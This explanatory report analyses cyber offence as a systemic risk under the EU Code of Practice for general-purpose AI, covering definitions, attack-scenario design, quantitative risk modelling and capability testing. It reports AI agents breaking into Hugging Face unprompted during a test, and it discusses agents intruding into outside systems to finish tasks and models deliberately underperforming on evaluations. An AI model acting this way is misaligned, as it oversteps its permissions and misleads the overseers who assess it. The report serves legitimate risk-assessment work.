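# Cyber offence as a systemic risk under the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

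## The Code of Practice and what it counts as cyber offence

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of its provisions deal with AI systems, which are products such as a tool that screens job applicants. One chapter deals with general-purpose AI models, the large models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which can perform many kinds of task and be built into other companies' products. A company that places such a model on the EU market is a provider. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists three duties for every provider: technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. It also lists heavier duties, including risk assessment and incident reporting, for providers of the most advanced models.

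The heavier duties concern systemic risk, which is roughly harm on the scale of the whole EU market that comes with the abilities of the most capable models. To help providers meet their duties, the Commission appointed independent experts to write a Code of Practice and published it on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter ("the Code") names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess. One is cyber offence, the risk that a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks. The others are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, loss of human control over a model, and harmful manipulation of people.

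### From the AI Act to the Code

Article 3(65) of the Act requires a systemic risk to be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the Union market, either through the model's reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, the harm must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, from the provider through the companies that build on the model to their customers.

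Under Article 51(1), a model counts as one "with systemic risk" if technical evaluation shows that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Because evaluation takes time, Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, to train it. This threshold doesn't measure skill at hacking or at anything else. A smaller model trained intensively on offensive security could fall below it, and the Commission would then have to rely on Article 51(1). The Commission can also change the threshold by delegated act as hardware and algorithms improve.

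Once a model is in this class, Article 55(1) requires its provider to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. The Article does not specify how to do this, and codes of practice are meant to fill the gap. Article 56 gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, the task of ensuring that the codes cover the Article 55 duties as well as the type and nature of the systemic risks.

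Article 55 of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk to assess and mitigate systemic risks, whether or not it has signed the Code. A Commission press release, quoted by the security professionals' association ASIS International, accurately uses the verb "mandate" for this duty. Only signatories, however, must treat cyber offence as a named risk under the Code's definition and procedure. Signing is voluntary, and the European Commission's general FAQ confirms that a signatory may withdraw at any time. A provider that doesn't sign would still struggle to leave cyber-attacks out of its assessment, because recital 110 of the Act mentions offensive cyber capabilities among the risks that deserve attention. Recitals explain a law and create no duties by themselves, but they weigh heavily in how courts and regulators read it.

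### What signing is worth

Adhering to the Code does not entitle a provider to a presumption of conformity, under which regulators assume that the provider complies with the Act. Under Article 55(2), providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, but only compliance with such a standard brings the presumption. Commentators have sometimes overstated the Code's legal effect. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described it as a "presumption of conformity". In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues included among the Code's objectives a recognition that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital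 omnibus on AI. Its recital 41 describes codes of practice as having limited legal effect and adds that they "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

Following the Code creates no presumption of conformity that the Commission would have to rebut before finding a breach, so a signatory that has completed every measure on cyber offence can still face a finding that its assessment fell short of Article 55. It is unclear how often this will happen, but the European Commission has told signatories that it will focus enforcement on whether they adhere to the Code and will trust them more for their openness. Providers outside the Code must show other adequate means of compliance, for instance through a gap analysis that compares their own measures with the Code's, and they can expect more requests for information and for access to their models. The Commission is therefore likely to use the Code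 to assess even companies that refuse to sign it.

An earlier version of the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 28 companies that had signed the whole Code of Practice. A later version lists 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Eight small organisations are no longer listed, and AI Studio Delta has been added. xAI, which develops the Grok models, signed only the Safety and Security chapter and must show compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. Meta is on neither version of the list. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the best-known Chinese developers, are also missing.

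The number of signatories is a poor measure of how well the Code covers cyber offence. According to the Commission, the Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models, though other companies may also sign it. Coverage is better judged by whether the few frontier developers have signed, and most of the American ones have.

*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out that a model kept in-house can still fall under the Act. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model also counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own AI system and makes that system available or puts it into service. The exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. This matters for cyber offence because a developer may well withhold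 a model from release over its hacking ability while its own staff continue to use it.

The duties took effect in stages:

- From 2 August 2025, the obligations for general-purpose models applied to new models.
- From 2 August 2026, the Commission could enforce them, with powers that include inspecting models and fining providers, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported.
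- By 2 August 2027, providers of models that were already on the market before August 2025 must comply, under the transitional rule in Article 111(3).

The digital omnibus did not change these dates. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, which is probably why some readers thought the whole Act had been delayed. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a law firm's summary, confirms that the omnibus neither suspends nor defers the obligations on general-purpose models. The omnibus did amend Article 56(6), removing the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity" within the Union. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate, taking the utmost account of the opinion of the AI Board (representatives of the member states), and publishes the result. The Commission and the Board had already confirmed the Code as adequate,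 so providers can still rely on it.

### The definition, phrase by phrase

Appendix 1.4(3) of the Code defines cyber offence in two sentences. The first covers risks from "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems", and gives critical infrastructure as an example of such systems. The second adds two ways of enabling such attacks and four technical routes.

The Code's definition of cyber offence depends mostly on the words "large-scale" and "sophisticated", but the Code attaches no figure to either. This is a little surprising, because the Code is more exact elsewhere. Its glossary describes the outside criminals a provider must protect its own model against as comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to one million euros on the operation. The Code gives no similar measure for the size of the attack that a model must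 not enable, so each provider has to supply its own, and two providers acting in good faith can choose different ones.

The definition gives "critical systems" as an example, since it introduces the phrase with "including". It covers an attack on power grids or hospitals, but also a large and skilled attack on, say, widely used business software.

The second sentence distinguishes two kinds of help. A model may significantly lower the barriers to entry for malicious actors, so that people who could not previously mount an attack now can. Or it may significantly increase the impact attackers achieve, mainly by making already competent people faster or helping them reach more victims. Because the two are joined by "or", a provider has to address both, and they call for different evidence. A study showing that beginners fail to complete an attack with the model's help addresses only the first,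 because a professional might need help with just one difficult step.

The four routes are automated vulnerability discovery, exploit generation, operational use and attack scaling. Vulnerability discovery means finding flaws in software, and exploit generation means producing code that takes advantage of a flaw. The Code does not define the other two, but "operational use" most naturally means carrying out an intrusion, and "attack scaling" extending an attack to many targets at once. Recital 110 of the Act already mentions vulnerability discovery, exploitation and operational use. The Code adds scaling, which is sensible because software can run in thousands of copies. The list opens with "e.g.", so a provider cannot dismiss another route, such as tricking employees into giving up passwords, just because the list omits it.

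Defenders also search for vulnerabilities, so a model's skill at finding them is not a harm in itself. The risk depends on who has access to that skill and how fast others can fix the vulnerabilities the model finds. The Code accounts for this by listing the offence-defence balance among the possible sources of systemic risk, along with the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors. The appendix does not specify how far a provider may count defensive benefits against offensive risk.

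Cyber offence was listed as a systemic risk before the Code was final. METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, a sample document that the evaluation organisation wrote for an imaginary developer and based mainly on the March 2025 draft, has the same four risks as the final text, with cyber offence first. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had sixteen commitments for providers of models with systemic risk, while the final chapter has ten. The draft also left out key performance indicators and told stakeholders not to expect any in the final version. Numerical indicators might have made the meaning of "significantly" more precise. Without them, that precision has to come from each provider's Framework, the document in which a signatory sets out how it assesses, accepts and mitigates systemic risks.

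### Ordinary crime and attacks nobody ordered

In doubtful cases, signatories to the Code are to interpret Appendix 1 in good faith, in light of the probability and severity of harm and the Act's definition of systemic risk. A recital adds that interpretation should follow the purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) shows how lawyers apply this kind of rule. It concerns a different part of the Code, on who inside a company is responsible for risk, but its method also applies here. The method starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, then considers the surrounding text and related law, then the purpose, with proportionality as a check.

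Ordinary crime, such as using a model to write a fraudulent email or to lock one small firm's files and demand a ransom, is neither large-scale nor sophisticated in the usual sense of those words. The Act's definition supports the same conclusion, because a risk that older or freely downloadable models create just as well is hardly specific to the most advanced ones.

The case is harder if ten thousand such criminals use the model. Each attack is modest, but together they could do serious damage across the EU market, and the cause would be a model that had lowered the barriers to entry. On a narrow reading, the Code's description of cyber offence still excludes this case, because the second sentence only illustrates the first and no individual attack is large or sophisticated. On a broader reading, the description includes it, because the second sentence refers to "offensive cyber operations"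 without repeating the two adjectives, and "attack scaling" seems to describe exactly this. The broader reading is better where the model itself makes the volume of attacks possible. It fits the purpose of the Code and Article 3(65), which covers impact on the market and spread at scale and doesn't require technical sophistication. Under this reading, not every misuse of a chatbot by a petty criminal is a systemic risk.

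A provider that adopts the narrow reading could still have to consider mass low-grade crime, because signatories must look for risks beyond the four named ones, drawing on examples that include risks to critical sectors, privacy and economic security. The classification would affect how the provider decides whether the risk is acceptable. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers for the four named risks, but may use different acceptance criteria for other risks where tiers are unsuitable.

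The other doubtful case is a model that attacks without being told to. "Enabling" suggests that someone else does the attacking, and "malicious actors" suggests people. The Code also has a separate risk, loss of control, for when humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. One could conclude that cyber offence is about misuse and that all unprompted attacks belong under loss of control.

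The text only partly supports such a clean division. The phrase "malicious actors" appears only in the part about barriers to entry, and the part about greater impact mentions no actor. The Code's general list of risk sources, which applies to all the named risks, includes the ability to operate autonomously, a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways, and "lawlessness", meaning action without reasonable regard to legal duties or to the legally protected interests of others. The glossary entry for insider threats does support the division, because it expressly covers hostile operations by AI models. The drafters could therefore have named models as attackers in the definition of cyber offence, but they did not. Some cases, however, fit loss of control poorly. For example, an agent might break into an outside computer because that was the quickest way to finish its task, while its operators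 could have stopped it at any moment had they been watching.

One such attack occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the incident reportable under the Act. The safest course for a provider is to describe the unprompted attack as a scenario under both cyber offence and loss of control. Otherwise both teams may overlook it, the cyber team because it considers only malicious users and the loss-of-control team because it considers only models that resist being switched off. If unprompted attacks count as cyber offence, the provider needs evidence of what its model tends to do as well as what it can do, and banning abusive customers leaves part of the risk unaddressed.

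The AI Office could settle both questions. It may issue guidance on the Code's concepts, and signatories have agreed to interpret the Code in line with its guidance on the Act. It also chairs a Signatory Taskforce meant to keep the Code's application consistent, and it will review the Code at least every two years.

### The model as weapon and the model as target

Cyber offence is distinct from the cybersecurity of the model itself. It covers attacks that a model helps carry out against others, and it falls under the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Commitment 6 covers attacks on the provider, above all theft of the model's parameters (the numbers that make up the trained model), and implements the duty of cybersecurity protection. Under this commitment, signatories define a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers they intend to withstand, including outside criminals and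 insiders, and then put matching protections in place.

A thief who copies a model's parameters can remove its refusals and run it where the provider cannot monitor it, so a provider that relies on these safeguards against cyber offence also relies on its security against theft. The Code therefore lists vulnerability to theft and weak infrastructure security among the sources of systemic risk. A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download, since stealing it would gain an attacker little. But the provider must still assess what the model could contribute to cyber-attacks.

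### Four steps and an early exit

Samwald and colleagues set out the full assessment in four steps, which a signatory must complete at least before placing a model on the market. The signatory first identifies the systemic risks, which always include cyber offence because the Code names it, and develops scenarios for each. It then analyses each risk by gathering outside information, testing the model, modelling the paths to harm, and estimating the harm's probability and severity. Next it decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria justified in its Framework and a safety margin. If the risk is not acceptable, the signatory adds safeguards or stronger security and starts again from identification, and it may proceed with the model only once the risk is acceptable. The signatory reports the outcome to the AI Office in a Model Report, runs lighter tests throughout the model's life,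 and repeats the full process when changed circumstances require it.

A provider can argue, without relying on safeguards, that a model is acceptably safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm in question. The strength of this "inability argument" depends on whether the provider's tests brought out everything the model can do.

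## Describing attack scenarios and estimating the harm

A provider must describe a harm and how someone would cause it before it can argue that its model is unable to cause that harm. The Code divides this work among Measures 2.2, 3.1, 3.3 and 3.4, and a signatory may have to repeat one step after learning something in another.

### What a scenario has to name

Measure 2.2 is a single sentence. It requires "appropriate" scenarios for each systemic risk, in an appropriate number and level of detail, and leaves the rest to the signatory. "Criminals use the model to attack a hospital" might pass as a scenario, but nobody could test a model against it or derive a probability from it. A usable cyber scenario has to name at least:

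- the actor, including skill, staff and money
- the target and how well it is defended
- what the model adds to what the actor could already do with other tools
- the path, meaning the steps from first preparation to damage
- the harm, in units that someone can count, such as euros or days without a working hospital

An inability argument needs much the same elements. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a template for cyber inability arguments that breaks the safety claim into scenarios with specific threat actors, ways of causing harm and targets.

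Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires testers to be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the misusers in the provider's scenarios would be, so a provider whose scenarios feature only amateurs can test less thoroughly. A new model does not qualify for lighter treatment as "similarly safe" to an older one if the provider can foresee a materially different scenario for it.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, show one way to choose scenarios systematically. The team, whose lead author works at the research organisation SaferAI, combined different actors, targets and types of attack. It placed actors on a five-level scale, from hobbyist hackers to the top-priority operations of the most capable states, and defined targets by grouping the sectors on American and British lists of critical infrastructure.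 It favoured attacks that have been common in the past, and dropped combinations that were unrealistic, nearly identical to others or unlikely to benefit from AI. Nine scenarios remained, from phishing (fraudulent messages) by amateurs to espionage by states. Two pairs of scenarios differ only in the size of the victim, so that the team could check whether AI lets the same attackers take on larger and better-defended targets.

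These selection rules favour common attacks, so new kinds are less likely to be included, and Murray and colleagues accept that their method can't handle entirely novel ones. The rules also leave out combinations where AI is expected to add little, which assumes part of the answer before anyone has made an estimate. All nine scenarios have a human attacker, so a provider worried about unprompted attacks, like the one on Hugging Face, has to write that scenario itself.

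Developers' voluntary policies are often vaguer than this. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) reviewed the cyber thresholds in these policies and found that they were typically not based on specific threat models. Anthropic's threshold, in the 2025 version they reviewed, listed kinds of attack but no attacker or target. The start-up Magic came closer to a scenario by describing a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million of computing on breaking critical infrastructure. For each outcome it wanted to prevent, such as the automated compromise of a fully patched corporate network, Meta gave a threat scenario and the capabilities it would require. That is close to what Measure 2.2 requires, although Meta has not signed the Code.

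### Information from outside the model

Measure 3.1 requires signatories to gather information that is relevant to the risk but not specific to one model. The Code lists eight example methods, from web searches to surveys of lay people, and the depth of the search depends on the risk. For cyber offence, incident data can show how often groups attack and what the damage costs. A market analysis shows what other available models can do and how much the new model adds. Forecasts indicate how long an estimate is likely to hold, and expert panels can estimate quantities that nobody has measured.

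Attack scenarios are typically built from incidents like the two that Anthropic reported in 2025 and Jackson and colleagues summarise. In one, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort data from 17 organisations in a month, with ransom demands of up to $500,000. In the other, a Chinese state-sponsored group ran an espionage campaign in which AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself. The first is evidence of lower barriers to entry, and the second that a capable attacker can do more.

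Cases like these don't yield a success rate, because that also requires a count of failures. Murray and colleagues point out that attackers publicise their successes, while victims can report only the attacks they detect and often prefer to keep quiet about those. There is little information on how often each step of an attack works for a given kind of attacker and defender.

Measuring what a model adds to attacks will also get harder with time. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, notes that the usual databases of software vulnerabilities don't record whether AI played a part. As attackers come to use AI routinely, researchers will also lose the chance to observe attacks carried out without it, which they need as a baseline. Controlled trials, in which some participants have the model and others don't, may then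 be the only way to get one.

### From a scenario to a sum

The Code's glossary defines risk modelling as a structured process for specifying the pathways through which a risk might materialise. Under Measure 3.3, signatories build on their scenarios in this modelling and take into account the information they have gathered, including test results. A simple model of a cyber-attack multiplies the same four factors that Murray and colleagues use: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. The product is the expected annual harm, meaning the average over many such years.

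The following example and its figures are invented. Criminal groups try to shut down the computers of hospital chains and demand a ransom. Without the model, 40 groups can do this. Each makes 2 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success causes EUR 50 million in damage. That gives 80 attempts, 4 successes and EUR 200 million in damage a year. With the model, 120 groups can do this and 8% of attempts succeed.

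| Invented case | Groups | Attempts per group | Success | Damage per success | Expected annual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 40 | 2 | 5% | EUR 50m | EUR 200m |
| With the model | 120 | 2 | 8% | EUR 50m | EUR 960m |
| With the model, no gain in success | 120 | 2 | 5% | EUR 50m | EUR 600m |
| With the model, larger gain in success | 120 | 2 | 12% | EUR 50m | EUR 1,440m |

The number of groups corresponds to "lowering the barriers to entry" in the Code's definition of cyber offence. The success rate and the damage per success correspond to "increasing the potential impact achieved", and attempts per group correspond to "attack scaling". Attempts stay constant here at two per group per year, but if the model also let each group attack four times a year, the central estimate would double to EUR 1,920 million.

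Expected harm rises by a factor of 4.8, with a factor of 3 from the additional groups and 1.6 from the better success rate. On the logarithmic scale that Murray and colleagues use to divide up such increases, the additional groups account for about 70%. The harm would triple even if the model improved nobody's chance of success. A provider that tested only whether the model makes experts more successful would therefore miss most of the increase.

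Writing out the sum also makes it easier to challenge the assumption that the 80 new groups succeed as often as the original 40. If the original groups succeed 8% of the time and the new ones only 4%, there are 12.8 successes a year instead of 19.2, and the expected harm is EUR 640 million.

### Whether "moderate" is enough

Measure 3.4 requires signatories to estimate the harm's probability and severity. The estimate may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative, and may use a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate format. The Code's examples range from a matrix that pairs a percentage range with a range of damage in euros to the single word "moderate", so the examples alone suggest that one word would be enough.

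But the same measure requires "at least state-of-the-art" methods of estimation, and a label such as "moderate" is only a way to report the result. The glossary defines best practice as what providers of these models accept, and the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology that goes beyond best practice. A provider therefore can't defend a bare label by showing that its competitors use one too. Measure 7.3 also requires the Model Report to contain the results of the risk modelling, a justification of the risks it describes, and the uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model, none of which a label provides on its own.

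What counts as state of the art is less clear. Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) observe in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* that neither the Act nor the Code explains how to determine it. They propose that a method should be technically feasible, proportionate in its burden and open to independent scrutiny. A label without reasoning fails the test of scrutiny. The Future Society (2026), a policy organisation that co-wrote the memo, recommends that the AI Office keep a register of state-of-the-art measures. Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on the state of the art in risk modelling. Without such guidance, the AI Office is therefore in a weak position to fault a signatory for choosing one serious method over another, though it can still fault a signatory that used no method.

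As an exception, a recital of the Code accepts a less advanced process where that process can conclusively rule out the systemic risk. For a model far weaker than others already on the market, an estimate of "low" with a short explanation may well be enough.

Semi-quantitative methods offer a middle way. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts a technique from the nuclear and aerospace industries. Assessors trace the paths from a system's characteristics to harm in society, place each risk in a band and document their assumptions and uncertainty. Tying a label to a band gives it a definite meaning, but a wide band can still hide large differences in risk. If "moderate" covers everything from EUR 100 million to EUR 1 billion a year, the invented hospital attacks are rated moderate with or without the model, even though the model raises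 the expected harm almost fivefold.

### Getting estimates from experts

The most detailed public attempt to quantify this risk follows a six-step procedure from *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), designed for systemic risks in general. The procedure starts with scenarios and ends with estimates of the probability that annual damage exceeds a given sum. Murray and colleagues applied it to their nine cyber scenarios. They first used threat reports, past cases and expert review to estimate the factors that determine the harm when attackers get no useful help from AI. They then estimated the same factors for attackers with unrestricted access to a model of a given ability.

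To estimate the chance of success, they divided each attack into steps with the help of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access or moving through a network. In their models an attack succeeds only if every included step succeeds, so the overall chance is a product:

P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁)

Each term is the chance of completing a step given that the previous one worked. Because these chances are multiplied, modest help at every step can greatly increase the chance that the whole attack succeeds. If an attack has ten steps and each works 80% of the time, about 11% of attacks succeed; at 90% per step, about 35% do. But if the attacker can't complete one of the steps, the attack fails, however much the model helps with the others.

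The team linked these factors to scores on two sets of test tasks. Cybench consists of 40 exercises in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench of 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report flaws. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They had to judge, for instance, how many groups would attack if they had a model that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. For each factor, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. The experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and estimated again. A single scenario, ransomware against small companies, had ten factors and five levels of difficulty, so it required 50 sets of estimates from each expert.

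The team combined the answers by fitting a probability distribution to each estimate and running a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws random values and records the total harm. Each draw took all its values from one expert, so the result reflects disagreement between experts that averaging their estimates first would have hidden.

The experts disagreed considerably, and much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities, though this is partly because a probability can't exceed 1. For quantities, the spread also grew with the difficulty of the tasks, so the estimates were least certain for the most capable models. The width of an expert's range did not reliably reflect how far the expert was from the group average. The correlation between the two ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, which suggests that some outliers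 were as confident as the other experts. One expert's figure for AI-assisted attackers was only a third of the figure without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. The distribution of total harm was so skewed that its mean lay above the range containing the middle half of the results.

For the other eight scenarios, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds instead of consulting human experts. On the ransomware scenario, where both kinds of estimate exist, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but some of their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large when calculated from the human experts' estimates. Most of the published results may therefore be too low. Jackson and colleagues also note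 that using a language model to estimate the danger of language models is somewhat circular.

With a model at the level of October 2025, expected harm was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and it rose most for phishing by amateurs. It fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. The rest of the decrease looks like an artefact, because the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which left out its most extreme values. With a model that could solve all the test tasks, the estimated risk was considerably higher. Models have improved a great deal since October 2025, so these later results are now more relevant.

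None of the four factors was the main driver in every scenario, so a provider can't deal with cyber offence by looking only at beginners or only at experts. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main driver. The team advises against basing decisions on its exact figures and offers them mainly for other experts to correct.

These models leave out how defenders might respond, on the grounds that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster. This omission matters because the Code lists the offence-defence balance among the sources of systemic risk. Jackson and colleagues' threshold paper proposes a method that can include defences. It uses Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables linked by arrows, with a table for each variable that gives its probability under every combination of its causes. Murray and colleagues also write their models in this form, but Jackson and colleagues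 use it to represent a wider system that includes defences as variables, and illustrate the approach with phishing. New evidence on one variable then updates the others. However, the tables grow fast, and a variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of 1,024 combinations. A standard network also can't represent attackers and defenders reacting to each other in a loop.

### The dispute over numbers

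The main argument for using numbers is that they make assumptions visible and comparable. Two experts may both call a risk "moderate" while one expects many clumsy attackers and the other a few very good ones. If they write down the factors, they can see where they disagree and look for evidence on that point. The Model Report also has to compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model, and it is hard to judge how much the safeguards achieve from two words on a scale.

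One objection to quantitative estimates is that the data are sparse. Catastrophic cyber-attacks have not happened, so no one can check a model of them against a record. The reply is that a qualitative label depends on the same sparse data and only makes the gaps harder to see. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) also points out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission successfully uses expert judgement to estimate the risks of nuclear power plants. This precedent is not decisive, however.

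Engineers can list and bound most of the ways a reactor can fail, but Jackson and colleagues stress that nobody can do this for a general-purpose model, so the nuclear case is a better argument for asking experts than for trusting their answers. A more direct remedy is to check their estimates one factor at a time, for example by comparing the estimated benefit to novices with the result of a trial in which novices use the model.

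Attackers also change their methods. Murray and colleagues mention the ransomware group Cl0p, which used to both steal and encrypt its victims' files but now increasingly only steals them. A risk model built around encryption would soon describe the wrong attack. The usual response is to revise the estimate whenever the evidence changes. Workshop participants preferred revisions triggered by events, such as a much more capable AI model or a new attack campaign, over a fixed schedule alone. This is sensible but slow, since one round of expert estimates can take weeks or months, and new AI models may arrive faster than that.

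The third objection is false precision. A figure such as EUR 960 million looks like a measurement even when it comes from four guesses. Adding factors doesn't necessarily help, because each new one may depend on the others, and the number of pairs rises from 10 with five factors to 45 with ten. Most current risk models assume the factors are independent, which is doubtful, since an AI model that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others. In the invented example, an AI model that turned out better than expected might raise the success rate to 12% and bring the number of groups to 200. The expected harm would then be EUR 2,400 million, well outside the range in the table.

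Defenders of quantification reply that providers should publish ranges, vary the inputs and compare several models built on different assumptions. If the models give different totals but the same safeguard helps most in all of them, that result is still useful. This reply is convincing for setting priorities but weaker for showing that a risk is acceptable, because a handful of scenarios covers only some of the ways to cause harm. Jackson and colleagues point out that a safety claim needs an upper bound, while many current methods in effect give a lower one.

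Averages can also hide rare but very large losses. If one in a thousand successful attacks in the invented example caused EUR 20 billion of damage instead of EUR 50 million, the average damage per success would rise to about EUR 70 million and the expected annual harm to about EUR 1,340 million. At 19 successes a year, however, such an attack would occur only about once in 52 years, so incident data from a few ordinary years would probably not include one. Since the Code is concerned with large-scale attacks, a provider should state the probability of very large losses separately from the average.

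Even a rough estimate can guide the tests. In the invented example, the largest part of the increase depends on how many more groups the model makes capable of attacking, so the provider most needs evidence on what less skilled attackers can do with it.

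## Testing whether a model can carry out cyber-attacks

The Code calls these tests model evaluations. Measure 3.2 requires signatories to run "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations for each systemic risk, and Appendix 3 explains how. As well as a model's abilities, the evaluations may examine its propensities (what it tends to do), its affordances (what its tools and surroundings let it do) and its effects. An argument that a model cannot carry out cyber-attacks depends mainly on the ability results. A successful attack in a well-run test shows that the model can do it, but a failed one may only mean that the testers did not get the best out of the model.

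### The Code's demands as a test plan

A provider designs its tests around its risk scenarios and the information it has gathered from outside the model. The Code lists possible methods, including question sets, red-teaming (in which testers play the attacker), simulations and studies of how much a model helps people, but requires none of these. It does require open-ended testing, in which testers explore the model without a fixed list of tasks and look for unexpected behaviour. For cyber offence, this could mean giving experienced hackers several days with the model, since fixed tasks measure only the abilities somebody thought to test.

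Appendix 3.1 requires "high scientific and technical rigour", which the glossary divides into three parts:

- **Internal validity** means that the result is accurate for the test as run. The glossary suggests large enough samples, keeping test tasks out of the training data and reading the records of individual runs closely. In a cyber test, a broken tool can make a capable model fail, and a solution posted online can make a weak one succeed.
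- **External validity** means that the result is a fair guide to behaviour outside the test. A provider can support this by documenting how its test network differs from a real company's.
- **Reproducibility** means that other people get consistent results from the same materials and conditions.

Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) had proposed these three standards for EU evaluations, along with portability, which the Code leaves out. Reproducibility is difficult for cyber tests because published tasks soon end up in training data. The Code lets a provider avoid this problem and still show reproducibility by releasing its tasks and code securely to the AI Office.

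Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to minimise the risk of underestimating a model's abilities, whether because the testers did a poor job of eliciting them or because the model deliberately underperformed. The suggested techniques include more computing time, better prompts, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and scaffolding, which is software that lets a model run commands and keep notes over a long task. Testers must be able to draw out as much ability as the attackers in the provider's scenarios could, and they must give the model at least the tools it will have in ordinary use. A few hours of testing in a plain chat window is therefore not enough for a scenario in which professional criminals work on one target for months.

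The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, describes joint guidance from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of such institutes that includes the EU. Under this guidance, testers should improve their elicitation over several rounds and keep settings comparable between models. The guidance is for outside evaluators who use existing automated tests, so it helps less with open-ended testing or new cyber ranges.

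Appendix 3.4 of the Code covers the people and resources needed for testing. A testing team needs both technical skill and knowledge of the risk. Indicators of this expertise include a relevant PhD, having developed a widely used evaluation method, or three years of work in the field. The team must have adequate access to the model, including, as appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards, because a refusal could otherwise be mistaken for a lack of ability. The team also needs enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineers to find bugs and refusals that artificially lower the scores.

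The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of appropriate testing time for most risks and methods, not as a fixed minimum. That time has to cover designing or adapting the tests, debugging them, running them and analysing the results. Four weeks may be enough for an existing set of tasks but is short for building a new cyber range. These rules apply only to the full assessment, not to the lighter tests that a provider runs at other times.

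### Kinds of cyber test

| Kind of test | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Question set | The model knows facts and methods that attackers use | Whether it can apply them |
| Capture-the-flag task | It can exploit a weakness in a prepared target | Whether it can link many steps across a network |
| Vulnerability discovery | It can find unknown flaws in real software | Whether attackers could use the flaws before defenders fix them |
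| Cyber range | It can carry an intrusion through from start to finish | Whether it could do so against active defenders |
| Study with human participants | It helps people of a given skill on the tasks in the study | Whether it helps with larger attacks or could act alone |

Question sets are the cheapest way to test a model, and a computer can grade the answers. They are most useful for ruling out weak models, because a model that doesn't understand basic networking is unlikely to break into a network. A high score is only weak evidence that a model can carry out an attack.

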